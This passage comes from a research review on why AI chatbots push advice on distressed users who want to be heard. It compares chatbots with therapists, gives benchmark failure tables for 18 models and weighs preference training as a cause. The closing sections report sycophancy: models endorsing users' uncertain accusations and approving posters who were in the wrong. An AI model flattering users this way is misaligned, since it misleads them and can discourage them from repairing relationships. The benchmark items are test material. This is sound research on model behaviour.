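The models also had the advantage of reflecting clients' needs and strengths more often than low-quality therapists did. They seem to have combined a fair amount of listening with a great deal of advice, which could still go wrong if the advice came too soon. Therapists in the high-quality human sessions reflected clients' emotions about five turns earlier than those in the low-quality ones.

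The classifier scored 57.7% at recognizing therapists' techniques, where 100% is perfect and random guessing scores 14.1%. Errors this frequent could easily distort a gap of 8.5 points, but they are less likely to account for one of 31.9. A more basic limitation is that BOLT measures departures from good motivational interviewing, which isn't the same as ignoring a wish to be heard. For example, a client who has come to cut down on drinking may welcome a plan. Chiu and colleagues suspect that preference training led the models to offer solutions so often.

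For their 2025 paper *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, Scholich, Barr and colleagues had 17 licensed therapists and seven chatbots respond to the same two invented stories, one message at a time. One story was about a couple's conflict involving their parents. The other was about depression and social anxiety, and later suicidal thoughts. The chatbots, in the versions available in May 2024, included GPT-4, Claude 3 Sonnet and the companion app Replika.

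| Average use | Therapists | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Requests for more detail | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| Suggestions | 3.0 | 7.4 |
| Teaching about psychology or therapy | 2.4 | 3.7 |
| Affirmations | 0.8 | 2.3 |
| Reassurances | 0.2 | 1.6 |
| Total words | 392.5 | 1,414.9 |

The chatbots made more than twice as many suggestions as the therapists, but they also wrote 3.6 times as many words. Per 1,000 words, they made about five suggestions and the therapists made nearly eight. The total matters more than the density because a distressed user still has to read every suggestion. But the higher total seems to reflect how much the chatbots wrote rather than a greater tendency to advise. They did more of most things, with the striking exception of asking the person to say more, which therapists did nearly twice as often in total and seven times as often per 1,000 words.

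The comparison has weaknesses. The scripted user sent the same next message whatever the reply, so a therapist's question never got an answer. The therapists were typing for a study and spent about 20 minutes on the two stories combined, which would have kept their replies short. Some of the suggestions were appropriate, since a person with suicidal thoughts may need to hear where to get help.

Long replies can be a problem even in therapy that calls for some problem solving. In *Therapy as an NLP Task* (Iftikhar, Ransom and colleagues, 2024), three clinical psychologists compared 27 text sessions led by trained peer counselors with 27 simulated sessions in which a model answered the same clients. All the sessions used cognitive behavioral therapy, which teaches people to question unhelpful thoughts. The psychologists found that the model dominated the conversation with long replies and tended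 to impose "one-size-fits-all" solutions.

### How the Goal Displacement Benchmark works

The most detailed recent figures come from Ariel and Laban, who tested 18 models on their 230 scenarios in March and April 2026. They sorted the scenarios by whether the user is distressed and whether a hard constraint rules out the obvious answer. In one scenario with such a constraint, a 52-year-old accountant wants to become a neurosurgeon, which takes at least 11 years of training.

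| | No hard constraint | Hard constraint |
|---|---|---|
| No distress | 65 practical questions with workable answers | 65 goals that can't work as stated |
| Distress | 35 messages that call for emotional support | 65 messages that call for comfort and practical help |

Raters score replies with a "deletion test." In most scenarios, they imagine removing the purely comforting sentences and judge whether a useful answer remains. After this deletion, one reply to a frightened, uninsured user newly diagnosed with diabetes says only that programs exist for people in that situation, without naming any.

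For the 35 emotional-support messages, raters reverse the test and remove the problem solving from the replies. One message resembles the coworker story, and the user adds, "I don't want advice." A sample reply says that this sounds really frustrating, then suggests talking to the manager, documenting the behavior and raising it formally. Removing the suggestions leaves only one sympathetic sentence.

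Ariel and Laban each scored every reply from 0 to 3 without knowing which model had written it. They counted a reply as a failure if its average score was at least 2, which for most scenarios means that the wrong kind of content takes up about half the reply. A warm paragraph followed by one suggestion would probably pass, so the share of replies with any unwanted advice could be much higher than the failure rate.

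### Results for 18 models

The table gives the failure rates for the two groups of distressed users. The first column is reverse displacement.

| Model | Problem solving in place of listening | Comfort in place of practical help |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.0% | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0% | 4.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 5.7% | 0.0% |
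| GPT-5.4 | 5.7% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 5.7% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.6% | 0.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8.6% | 1.5% |
| GPT-4o | 15.2% | 3.1% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 17.1% | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.0% | 26.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 22.9% | 0.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 22.9% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 25.7% | 21.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 34.3% | 53.8% |
| Nemotron | 37.1% | 7.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 41.9% | 20.0% |

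Ariel and Laban class seven of these models as frontier models. Together, these seven failed on 8.2% of the emotional-support messages. Two older ones, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, produced 13 of the 20 failures. The other five failed on 7 of 175 messages, or 4%.

The table shows that Mistral 7B failed more often than the Gemini models, but it can't rank the models near the top. With only 35 messages, each one is worth nearly 3 percentage points, so the difference between Gemini 2.5 Pro at 0% and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 5.7% is two replies. A model with no failures in 35 tries could still have a true failure rate of nearly 10%, and the 95% confidence interval for Mistral 7B runs from 26% to 59%. Each model also answered each message only once, and a second attempt might have gone differently.

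Models seem more likely to give advice when a message is about money. Four of the 35 messages are about finances, and both of GPT-5.4's failures were among them. DeepSeek-V3 failed on three of the four. When a user described losing about $40,000 in cryptocurrency, Mistral 7B offered sympathy and then turned to what could be learned from the loss. Models also tried to solve problems when the user hardly had one. When a user mentioned coming across an old dissertation while moving, Nemotron suggested a publication.

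### The opposite failure

A model could avoid reverse displacement by never giving advice, so the second column matters as much as the first. Claude Sonnet 4.6 handled the uninsured diabetic user well, acknowledging the fear and then naming a low-cost insulin and manufacturers' assistance programs. Another user had discovered an affair and had children, a mortgage and a trip the following week. Llama 3 8B told this user to process their emotions and lean on friends.

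Frontier models erred more often by problem solving too much (8.2%) than by giving too little practical help (0.9%). DeepSeek-V3, the extreme case, never gave comfort in place of practical help but failed on 8 of the 35 messages that called for listening. Smaller open models, which anyone can download and run, failed about equally often in both directions. A single score for "warmth" would not show whether a model needs to comfort users more or less.

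Ariel and Laban's headline figure for the opposite failure, which they call trap displacement, is a less suitable comparison because it also includes users who have an unworkable goal but aren't distressed. For example, GPT-4o-mini gave a 62-year-old who dreamed of becoming an airline pilot ten steps to follow and never mentioned that airline pilots must retire at 65. The reply got the worst possible displacement score, but its main fault is bad advice, and most of that advice would remain if the encouragement were removed.

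### Whether larger models do better

Ariel and Laban write that reverse displacement "barely moves with scale." This is true if scale means the number of parameters, the values a model learns in training. Open models with at most 8 billion parameters failed on 31.7% of the emotional-support messages, compared with 25.7% for those with at least 32 billion. With so few replies, that gap could easily be chance. Within a family, the larger model did slightly worse. Llama 3.1 failed on seven messages at 8 billion parameters and nine at 70 billion, and Qwen 2.5 failed on six at 32 billion and eight at 72 billion.

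The claim is misleading if scale means general capability. The frontier models and their cheaper versions, such as GPT-5.4-mini, had a combined failure rate of 7% of messages, compared with 28% for the open models in the other two groups. Ariel and Laban tested the differences among their four groups statistically and found them far too large to be due to chance.

Model size probably doesn't explain that gap, because several cheaper models did at least as well as the flagship models from the same developer. GPT-4o-mini failed on two messages and GPT-4o on five, while Claude Haiku 4.5 failed on two and Claude Sonnet 4.6 on three. Newer versions also often did better than older ones in the same tier. For example, Llama 3 8B failed on 12 messages and Llama 3.1 8B on seven. The differences are small, and Gemini's flagship went slightly the other way, but together they suggest that how developers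 train a model matters more than its size.

### Obeying a request or recognizing a wish

Ariel and Laban list the opening words of all 35 emotional-support messages, and only one, "I just need to vent," opens by saying what the user wants. In one message printed in full, a teacher retiring after 34 years says only that they don't know who they are "without a classroom full of kids." A model has to recognize, without being told, that this user is grieving and may not want a list of places to volunteer.

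Other messages may state a wish after the opening words, so the 35 messages probably test both obeying a stated wish and recognizing an unstated one. They test recognition more than the venting example suggests. Technical errors kept GPT-4o and Mistral 7B from answering that example, so it doesn't affect their scores.

Most people would probably recognize what these users need. Two lay raters chose which of four descriptions best matched what each person needed, and for the emotional-support messages they chose the one about empathy 96% of the time. Their task was easier than writing a reply with no descriptions to choose from.

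A larger problem is that Ariel and Laban use the messages to represent distress, but many of the users aren't distressed. About a third of the messages open with good news, such as a place at medical school, a marriage proposal or a clear cancer scan. Unrequested advice may be tactless in reply, but these users weren't looking for comfort. Other messages concern something painful, such as a miscarriage, a biopsy or the death of a dog.

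Models may do worse on painful messages. Ariel and Laban labeled 11 of the 35 messages "obvious," and nine of those are good news or nostalgia. Across all 18 models, the failure rate was 9% on the obvious messages and 18% on the rest. This comparison is rough because the rest aren't all painful, but the overall rates may well understate how often models push advice on people who are upset.

The messages may also differ from what people really send. Ariel and Laban wrote them all, mostly in calm, complete sentences. In the Reddit posts that Chi and colleagues collected, people swore far more and used "wish" much more often when they were venting than when they wanted advice. These signs might help a model tell that a real user is venting, but real messages can also be longer and more muddled, which would make it harder.

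### Strategy preference bias

Researchers have also studied whether models rely on the same few kinds of support, whatever the conversation calls for. They call this tendency strategy preference bias and often measure it on ESConv, the collection in which trained supporters labeled each message with one of eight strategies. A model reads a conversation up to a certain point, chooses a strategy and writes the next message. The researchers then compare its choice with the human supporter's.

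*Mitigating Strategy Preference Bias in Emotional Support Conversation via Uncertainty Estimations* (Zhou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) scores accuracy and bias separately, following earlier work. Equally accurate models can differ in bias. Suppose, for example, that a human supporter asked a question in 20 turns and made a suggestion in another 20. One model suggests in ten of the question turns and asks in ten of the suggestion turns. Another makes a suggestion in all 40. Both match the human 20 times, but only the second is biased, because it makes suggestions twice as often as the human did.

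A model with a high bias score doesn't necessarily give too much advice, since it could be overusing questions or reassurance. The human supporter's choice is also only one reasonable option. Another supporter might have reflected where this one made a suggestion, and the person seeking help never said which they would have preferred.

Zhou and colleagues think the bias starts in pretraining, and that uneven examples in later training are only part of the cause. They had a model respond several times at the same point in a conversation. They classed the case as "highly known" if the model always matched the human's strategy, "weakly known" if it sometimes did, and "unknown" if it never did. In their account, a model falls back on familiar strategies when its knowledge is weak. If the human had responded to the coworker story with a question and the model gave advice all ten times, the case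 would be "unknown," even though the model was consistent.

This account is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Zhou and colleagues infer what a model knows from how often it matches the human, so poor results on "unknown" cases are unsurprising. They used the categories to design further training, which reduced the bias in two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. However, the training could have worked even if the account is wrong.

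### Compared with ordinary people

In some studies, AI replies contained more comfort and less advice than human ones. In the experiments by Yin, Jia and Wakslak, outside raters judged that the AI's messages offered more emotional support and fewer practical suggestions than people's messages did. In the Lend an Ear experiment, the newer models also gave less advice than the human participants.

These results conflict with BOLT less than they seem to. Therapists learn to hold back advice, but in Feng and Magen's experiment, about 70% of ordinary people's replies to a friend's complaint contained advice. A model that advised in half its replies could therefore seem pushy compared with a therapist, even though it advised less often than a friend would. The instructions also differed. Lend an Ear told the models they were practicing empathic communication, whereas Ariel and Laban gave models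 only the user's message.

The results also depend on what researchers count as advice. Kumar and colleagues counted advice broadly, including encouragement to stay strong, to lean on friends or to tell a relative that they are loved. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (2026) separates advice from information, so "Sunshine is good for your mental health" counts as information, though a user who wanted to be heard might well take it as advice to go outside.

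Comparing single replies may also make models look better than they would over a whole conversation. Iftikhar and colleagues describe a study in which health professionals preferred a chatbot's answer to a doctor's 78.6% of the time, across 195 medical questions from Reddit. In their own study of whole sessions, the long replies that had seemed caring in earlier research gave clients less room to take part. The Goal Displacement Benchmark also covers only the first reply, so a model that passes could still start giving advice in the second.

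There is little evidence on the newest models. The benchmark's most recent models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic are GPT-5.4, GPT-5.4-mini, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Problem solving crowded out listening in 9 of their 175 replies, about one in 20. Ariel and Laban tested them without a system prompt, the standing instructions that a company can add before a user's message, so they may behave differently in a consumer app. Chi and colleagues tested the later GPT-5.6 and found it more comforting when people were venting, but they didn't measure how much advice it gave.

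## Does preference training cause the habit of advising?

Most of the models in these studies had been through preference training, which makes it an obvious suspect for their unwanted advice. Chiu and colleagues think it is a likely reason for the amount of problem solving they measured, because preference training rewards helping users finish tasks and giving them advice. They didn't test this. Spelled out, the argument has four steps:

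1. Raters prefer replies that look complete.
2. A reward model trained on their choices learns to treat length and lists as signs of a good reply.
3. Training against the reward model makes those features more common than the raters' choices would justify.
4. When someone describes a painful day, the chatbot therefore sends a long reply full of suggestions.

Researchers have tested the first three steps mostly on ordinary questions, such as requests for travel tips or health facts. The last step, the one that matters for listening, has the least direct evidence.

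### How a small bonus can change the reply

A reward model gives each reply a score. Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, give the usual formula for turning two scores into the chance that a rater prefers reply A to reply B:

P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

When two responses have equal scores, there is a 50% chance that a rater will prefer either one, and a one-point lead raises the chance for the higher-scoring response to 73%. Developers fit the reward model by adjusting its scores until these chances match raters' choices.

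*Data Selection for LLM Alignment Using Fine-Grained Preferences* (2025) splits the score into a quality part and a part proportional to length. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model could answer the coworker story with either a two-sentence reflection or six tips. The reflection is the better reply, but raters slightly favor length, by 0.004 points per word, and the reward model learns this bias.

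| | Two-sentence reflection | Six tips |
|---|---|---|
| Quality | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Length | 30 words | 230 words |
| Length bonus | 0.12 | 0.92 |
| Total score | 2.12 | 2.42 |

On quality alone, raters would choose the tips 38% of the time. With the length bonus, they choose them 57% of the time.

Training can turn this slight majority into a strong habit. Developers usually penalize the model for drifting too far from where it started. If the strength of that penalty is β, ideal training would multiply the probability of each reply by e^(score/β) and then rescale the probabilities to add up to 1. With β at 0.1, the tips' lead of 0.30 multiplies their odds by e^3, or about 20. A model that started out reflecting four times as often as it gave tips would end up giving tips five times as often as it reflected, or 83% of the time, even though raters chose the tips only 57% of the time. Without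 the length bonus, the same training would have almost eliminated the tips.

Real training doesn't reach this ideal, and the result depends heavily on the size of the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) points out that two reward models can rank every pair of replies the same way and still produce different chat models if one spreads its scores further apart.

### What raters choose

Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, looked for features that predict which reply is preferred in seven preference datasets. They used a small neural network to find how paired replies tend to differ and a language model to describe each difference. They estimated how much each feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen, holding length constant. The table lists the features most closely related to the choice between listening and advising.

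| Preference data | Feature of the reply | Change in chance of winning (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Community Alignment | Actionable steps instead of abstract advice about mindset | +17 |
| Community Alignment | Focus on emotions, empathy and mental well-being | −5 |
| Community Alignment | Prose instead of lists | −48 |
| HH-RLHF | Direct advice instead of clarifying questions | +7 |
| Tulu | Short, minimal reply | −34 |
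| PRISM | Generic emotional support instead of actionable advice | +7 |
| Reddit | Anecdotes or encouragement instead of concrete guidance | +10 |

The preference for lists and against very short replies is strong and would count against a two-sentence reflection. The preference for advice over comfort is much less clear. In Community Alignment, the actionable steps mostly beat vaguer advice. Only the PRISM and Reddit features directly compare comfort or encouragement with practical help, and in both the comforting reply did better. Movva and colleagues also warn that these features may not have caused people's choices, although a reward model can learn from them either way.

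Few of the prompts in such data are likely to be emotional disclosures. A rater can reasonably prefer a list for someone planning a trip, but the reward model does harm if it scores a list just as highly for someone who has just been humiliated at work. A single reward model would also mostly learn the majority's preference, although Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of Community Alignment's raters prefer paragraphs to lists.

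### Length and lists in reward models

By 2023, Prasann Singhal and colleagues had linked preference training to longer replies. Later work traced the effect partly to reward models that scored longer replies higher regardless of quality.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tested this by rewriting replies so that, as far as possible, only one feature changed. For example, they turned a sentence about the benefits of exercise into a numbered list, or padded it without adding anything useful. On average, four reward models and three chat models acting as judges chose the list 89.5% of the time and the padded reply 60.1% of the time.

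People mostly agreed with the reward models' preference for lists. When three people judged each pair, the reward models disagreed with the majority on only about 15% of the pairs that tested lists. In a sample of the reward models' training data, people had chosen the list 65.5% of the time when only one of the two replies had one. The reward models therefore seem to have learned the preference from raters and amplified it somewhat. Across all five features in the study, which included jargon and vagueness, the reward models' choices correlated positively with the feature (0.36), while people's choices correlated slightly negatively (−0.12). Error is a better explanation than amplification for some of the features other than lists.

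Newer reward models may no longer favor length. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five of them on school math problems, using correct answers of about 170 words and padded versions of about 480. An older model favored the padded answers. Several newer ones scored the padded answers so low that they sometimes ranked a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Their developers had chosen the training data to remove the bias toward length, and seem to have overcorrected.

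They also found that adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to a correct answer reduced the reward models' accuracy by 22.6% on average. This may matter more for listening, because complex reflections are guesses and good ones are often tentative. If the penalty carries over from quiz answers to conversation, "I may be wrong, but it sounds as if staying quiet is what bothers you" would score lower than "Email your manager tonight." They did not test this.

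Even with a biased reward model, developers can prevent replies from getting longer. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) trained Alibaba's Qwen3-8B with a standard method, which generates several replies to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The average reply on one benchmark doubled, from 1,171 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 2,343. With a corrected method, the average reached only 1,178, while the benchmark score rose from 77.2 to 92.8. *Rufus-Air* (2026), an openly published training recipe, subtracts points from replies that run too long. *MiniMax-M1* (2025) found that fixes made before training often failed, so it monitored reply length during training and recalibrated the reward model when replies grew.

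These corrections weaken the argument as it applies to recent models, though they may not help a user who wants to be heard. *Reward Bias Substitution* argues that suppressing one bias can push training toward others. If a developer removed the reward for length but kept the one for lists, a model could learn to send six short tips instead of six long ones.

A chatbot could fill 200 words with sympathy, so a long reply need not contain advice. Still, training that favored longer replies, but not advice, could explain why the chatbots in Scholich and colleagues' study made more suggestions than therapists but fewer per 1,000 words.

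### Questions and acknowledgments

Preference training might also make models worse at listening by discouraging them from checking what the user means. *Grounding Gaps in Language Model Generations* (Shaikh, Gligorić and colleagues, 2023) studies three ways people make sure they understand each other. A listener can ask a clarifying question ("Do you mean the whole idea, or just the slides?"), ask a follow-up question ("Had you told your manager about it before?"), or acknowledge what was said. The paper counts an acknowledgment only if it was the whole message.

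The researchers took 100 conversations from ESConv, stopped before each of the supporter's messages and had a model write that message instead. Follow-up questions appeared in 27.9% of the human supporters' messages and 10.8% of GPT-3.5's. None of GPT-3.5's messages contained a clarifying question.

To find out which stage of training was responsible, the researchers trained a small open model, Mistral 7B. They first fine-tuned it on example conversations and then used direct preference optimization. They tested ten versions from each stage, measuring how well the model's choices of when to question or acknowledge agreed with the human supporter's. Fine-tuning made no detectable difference to agreement, but agreement fell for all three acts as preference training went on.

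The frequencies are less consistent with the idea that preference training drives out listening.

| Share of messages | Human supporters | After fine-tuning | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow-up question | 27.9% | 20.0% | 16.0% |
| Acknowledgment alone | 12.9% | 12.1% | 19.1% |
| Clarifying question | 3.1% | 0.5% | 0.9% |

After preference training, the model asked slightly fewer follow-up questions but came to give bare acknowledgments more often than the human supporters did. A bare acknowledgment contains no advice, so in this respect the training moved the model away from problem solving. The model often gave these acknowledgments at the wrong moments, which is poor listening but a different fault from pushing solutions.

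Shaikh and colleagues also tested Llama 7B models that other researchers had trained on real people's choices. After preference training, questions and acknowledgments were 7% to 12% less common on average, depending on the method, and agreement with human supporters fell by around 40%.

The preference data are a plausible explanation for the habit. In UltraFeedback, the dataset used for the Mistral experiment, 13.8% of the preferred replies contained a question, compared with 18.4% of the rejected ones. An AI model made those choices, so they are weak evidence of what people prefer. Humans made the choices in HH-RLHF, and they also tended to prefer direct advice to clarifying questions.

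Later work suggests that the loss depends on what training rewards. *Abstain-R1* (2026) used reinforcement learning to reward a small model for declining unanswerable questions and clarifying what was wrong with them. The model got much better at both, and its replies became shorter. In *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026), people worked with an assistant on an image task. Training the assistant to ask better questions brought the results closer to the reference and roughly halved the text it generated, most of which was internal reasoning. Neither study involved anyone in distress or trained on raters' general preferences, but they make it hard to argue that rewarding a model for its replies must stop it from asking questions.

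### Rating one reply at a time

A rater who compares two replies to the coworker story doesn't see how the user responds to either. One reply offers six things to try, while the other only reflects what the user said. The reflection may help later, if the user responds that the coworker is also their closest friend at work and that they can't bear to lose the friendship. Emailing the manager a dated draft would then be poor advice, and the chatbot could avoid suggesting it. The rating gives the reflection no credit for this, and it doesn't penalize the tips if the user reads them, feels misunderstood and closes the app.

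Shaikh and colleagues similarly criticize preference training, which they say optimizes a single step of a conversation. Chiu and colleagues contrast this with therapy, which succeeds if someone changes over many sessions. Developers can instead train on whole conversations, though that makes it harder to tell which reply produced the result.

Some of the benefit of listening is immediate, however. A person can feel understood as soon as they read the reply, and could report this in a rating if they are the one rating it.

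According to Chiu and colleagues, preference training relies on a "third person without relevant expertise." This fairly describes Bharadwaj and colleagues' raters, who judged answers to other people's questions. It fits PRISM and Community Alignment less well, since their participants rated replies in conversations they had started. But the researchers asked them to talk about values, and someone who raises abortion or religion for a study is in a different position from someone whose partner has just left them.

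Onlookers who read two replies to a stranger's worry could easily overrate advice. They are in much the same position as the helpers in Shu and colleagues' study, who overestimated how useful anxious people would find advice. But the helpers also overestimated how much sad people would value comfort, so the error may depend on the emotion. Onlookers can also miss faults that clinicians notice, such as endorsement.

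Raters may sometimes have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often make up an answer on the spot, influenced by how the question is worded. When they removed the most inconsistent raters from data on harmful content, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts. Raters seem at least as likely to improvise when judging which reply would comfort a stranger. Outsiders would find this hard to check, because developers choose and instruct raters in very different ways and often don't explain why, as *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) reports.

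### The OLMo-2 checkpoints

The most direct test of the hypothesis compares the same model before and after preference training. Companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't release versions of their models from earlier in training, but the Allen Institute for AI does for its OLMo-2 family. Ariel and Laban ran the Goal Displacement Benchmark on the 7-billion-parameter base model, the model after supervised fine-tuning, and the model after direct preference optimization. They also compared a base and a finished version of Qwen 2.5 7B, and two releases of Mistral 7B.

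| Model | Problem solving in place of listening | Comfort in place of practical help |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2, base | 91.4% | 52.3% |
| OLMo-2, after supervised fine-tuning | 31.4% | 52.3% |
| OLMo-2, after preference training | 34.3% | 13.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, base | 42.9% | 46.2% |
| Qwen 2.5, finished | 34.3% | 12.3% |
| Mistral, version 0.2 | 28.6% | 29.2% |
| Mistral, version 0.3 | 17.1% | 12.3% |

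The model failed on 11 of the 35 emotional-support messages before preference training and on 12 afterward. If preference training had created the advice default, reverse displacement should have been low after supervised fine-tuning and then risen. Nearly all of the change came during supervised fine-tuning, which lowered the rate from 91.4% to 31.4%.

The earlier drop mostly shows the model learning to hold a conversation. A base model often continues a message instead of answering it, or produces text that makes little sense, and the judges counted both as failing to give support. Ariel and Laban warn against reading the 91.4% as a measure of how much advice the base model gave.

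Preference training greatly reduced the other failure. Among replies to distressed users who also needed practical help, the share that offered only comfort fell from 52.3% to 13.8%. This fits part of the hypothesis, since the training evidently taught the model to include something useful. But if it had simply added advice to every reply, replies to emotional-support messages should have become noticeably worse.

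With only 35 messages, one reply to each and a single small model, the comparison could easily miss a rise of 10 percentage points. Two language models, GPT-4.1 and Kimi-K2, scored the replies, and GPT-4.1 found failures considerably more often. Ariel and Laban checked some of the replies themselves but don't report separate results for the emotional-support messages. The percentages also aren't comparable with their main results, which human raters scored.

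A subtler objection is that supervised fine-tuning can pass on the effects of preference training. Developers often fine-tune on replies written by an existing chatbot. UltraChat, which Shaikh and colleagues used, consists of conversations generated by ChatGPT, which had already been through preference training. If OLMo-2's examples included replies of this kind, the model could have learned the habit of advising from them before its own preference training.

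Even so, the comparison is good evidence that a model can default to giving advice without going through preference training itself, and weaker evidence that preference training leaves the habit unchanged. The newest commercial models in the benchmark seldom failed on the emotional-support messages, although their developers use preference training or something close to it. A model can evidently go through preference training as companies now practice it and still give little unwanted advice.

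### Other possible causes

Models may instead learn to advise from pretraining text, since people so often give each other unrequested advice. The base models' replies should show whether this is true, but they are too erratic to tell how much of the models' failure was advice. Pretraining also can't explain why DeepSeek's V3 showed far more reverse displacement than R1, since both started from the same base model.

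Instruction data are a stronger candidate. Developers fine-tune models largely on tasks that the model should do right away, such as summarizing a report or fixing some code. Only 11.8% of the conversations in UltraChat contain a question from the assistant. A model trained on thousands of completed tasks might well treat a story about a coworker as one more task. The OLMo-2 result fits this explanation, because the model already had the habit after supervised fine-tuning. Shaikh and colleagues' Mistral model fits less well, since after the same stage it sent bare acknowledgments about as often as human supporters did.

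System prompts can also strongly affect how much advice a model gives. Chiu and colleagues told their models to act as a professional therapist who provides "evidence-based therapy to help clients," which could itself sound like a request for solutions. When they changed the instructions to discourage problem solving, GPT-4's use of it fell from 47.6% to 26.5%. The two Llama 2 models dropped by about 15 percentage points, while GPT-3.5 barely changed. But system prompts can't be the whole explanation, because Ariel and Laban used none and still found plenty of unwanted advice.

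Instructions can also overcorrect. When Shaikh and colleagues told GPT-3.5 to ask more questions and show more empathy, its follow-up questions rose from 10.8% of messages to 42.3%, well above the human rate. It still often asked them at points where the human supporter had done something else.

Having to answer every message probably also makes the habit of advising worse in long conversations, but it doesn't explain how the habit starts. After a few reflections, a chatbot may have little left to reflect back, and suggestions are an easy way to fill a reply. If this were the main cause, advice should appear late in a conversation. But in Chiu and colleagues' simulated sessions, GPT-4 started problem solving half a turn earlier than the average therapist and planning 2.6 turns earlier, and the Goal Displacement Benchmark finds unwanted advice in the first reply.

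Of these candidates, the evidence best supports instruction data as a source of the habit, while preference training seems able to strengthen or weaken it depending on whom developers ask for ratings and what they reward. A fairly inexpensive experiment could test this. Researchers could fine-tune one base model on two sets of examples, one made up of tasks and the other including conversations in which someone mostly listens. They could then give copies of each model preference training with ratings from either onlookers or the people who wrote the disclosures. Counting how often each copy gives unwanted advice would show how much the examples and the ratings each contribute.

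## When listening is the wrong response

A chatbot can stop giving unwanted advice and still answer a distressed person badly, even if the reply is what they hoped for. It may agree too readily about who was to blame, or keep quiet about something urgent because the user said they only wanted to vent.

### Accepting the anger and accepting the verdict

A chatbot could answer the coworker story with "Of course you're angry. You had to sit there while someone else got the credit for an idea you see as yours." It could also write, "Of course you're angry. Your coworker stole your idea and was counting on you to keep quiet." The chatbot accepts the anger in both replies, but in the second it also agrees that the coworker stole the idea and gives the coworker a motive the user never mentioned.

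In the scoring rules for their study of GPT-5.6, Chi and colleagues distinguish two kinds of endorsement: agreeing with the user's moral judgment ("That was unfair") and stating an uncertain fact or motive as if it were certain ("They clearly don't respect you"). A reply can also mention the user's suspicion without adopting it, as in "So from where you're standing, it felt deliberate."

Validation is harder to separate from endorsement than these examples suggest. Calling someone's anger understandable implies that something happened that would anger a reasonable person. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that people often took replies as approval of a user's conduct even when the replies were meant to be neutral about it.

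Endorsement is also sometimes right. An assistant shouldn't tell someone whose partner has hit them that it felt wrong "from where you're standing." Chi and colleagues accept that moral agreement can help someone who has been treated unfairly. They are concerned about replies that treat an uncertain interpretation as settled, as the second reply to the coworker story does.

### How much GPT-5.6 endorses

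Chi and colleagues had GPT-5.6 answer each Reddit post in three ways: with no special instruction, as a friend, and as a therapist. Qwen3.8-Max and Claude Sonnet 5 then scored the roughly 9,000 replies for nine behaviors, which fell into three groups. Soothing covers comfort, calming language, and assurances of worth. Reframing covers other ways of seeing the events, general psychological knowledge, and gentle disagreement. Endorsing covers agreement about blame, agreement about motives or outcomes, and language more heated than the user's own.

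How much a reply soothed was almost unrelated to how much it endorsed (a correlation of 0.04), so a model can comfort people without taking their side. Each endorsing behavior appeared in 19% to 40% of replies.

Venting posts drew more soothing than advice-seeking posts, and also more endorsement, by 0.31 standard deviations. The endorsement gap shrank to 0.23 when the researchers controlled for the posts' length, negativity, topic and amount of conflict. The people who most want to be heard therefore seem somewhat more likely to be told they are right. But mostly different people wrote the two sets of posts, so something else about the writers or their troubles could explain part of the gap.

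The table shows how each persona changed the replies, in standard deviations, compared with no instruction.

| Persona | Soothing | Reframing | Endorsing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friend | +0.35 | −0.08 | +0.21 |
| Therapist | +0.48 | +0.22 | −0.10 |

Each persona came from an instruction only two sentences long. "Friend" replies stated other people's motives, or how things would turn out, as fact 13 percentage points more often than "therapist" replies, and agreed with the user about blame 7 points more often. The gap in endorsement was wider for venting posts, which matters because a companion app may well present itself as a friend to people who come to vent.

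To test whether readers notice endorsement, Chi and colleagues asked two raters from a university counseling program to score 60 of the replies. They also recruited 94 US adults without clinical training, who used a simpler version of the scoring rules. The lay raters caught 18 of the 30 endorsements (60%) that both trained raters had marked. When both trained raters had marked an endorsing behavior as absent, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time.

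Chi and colleagues call this a blind spot, which may be too strong. With only 30 instances, the true rate could be from 42% to 75%. The lay raters also caught only 67% of the reframing that both trained raters marked, so endorsement may not be especially hard to see. Even the trained raters agreed much less about endorsement (0.40, where 1 is perfect) than about soothing (0.80). But the lay raters had definitions and were looking for these behaviors in replies to strangers, so someone reading a sympathetic reply to their own story would probably notice less.

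Chi and colleagues did not measure effects on users, so their results can't show whether endorsement made anyone angrier, more certain or less willing to make peace.

### What agreement does to people in a quarrel

Researchers have measured some of these effects in experiments on sycophancy. Cheng and colleagues first gave 11 models 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole where the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, the models gave responses approving of the poster's conduct in 51% of cases.

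They then ran three experiments with US participants. In the first two, people imagined being the person at fault in one of four such disputes and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, people recalled a real conflict of their own and discussed it with a model over eight turns. Everyone then rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologizing. The table shows how these ratings, on scales from 1 to 7, differed between approval and disapproval.

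| Experiment | Participants | Feeling in the right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, with the reply's tone varied | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
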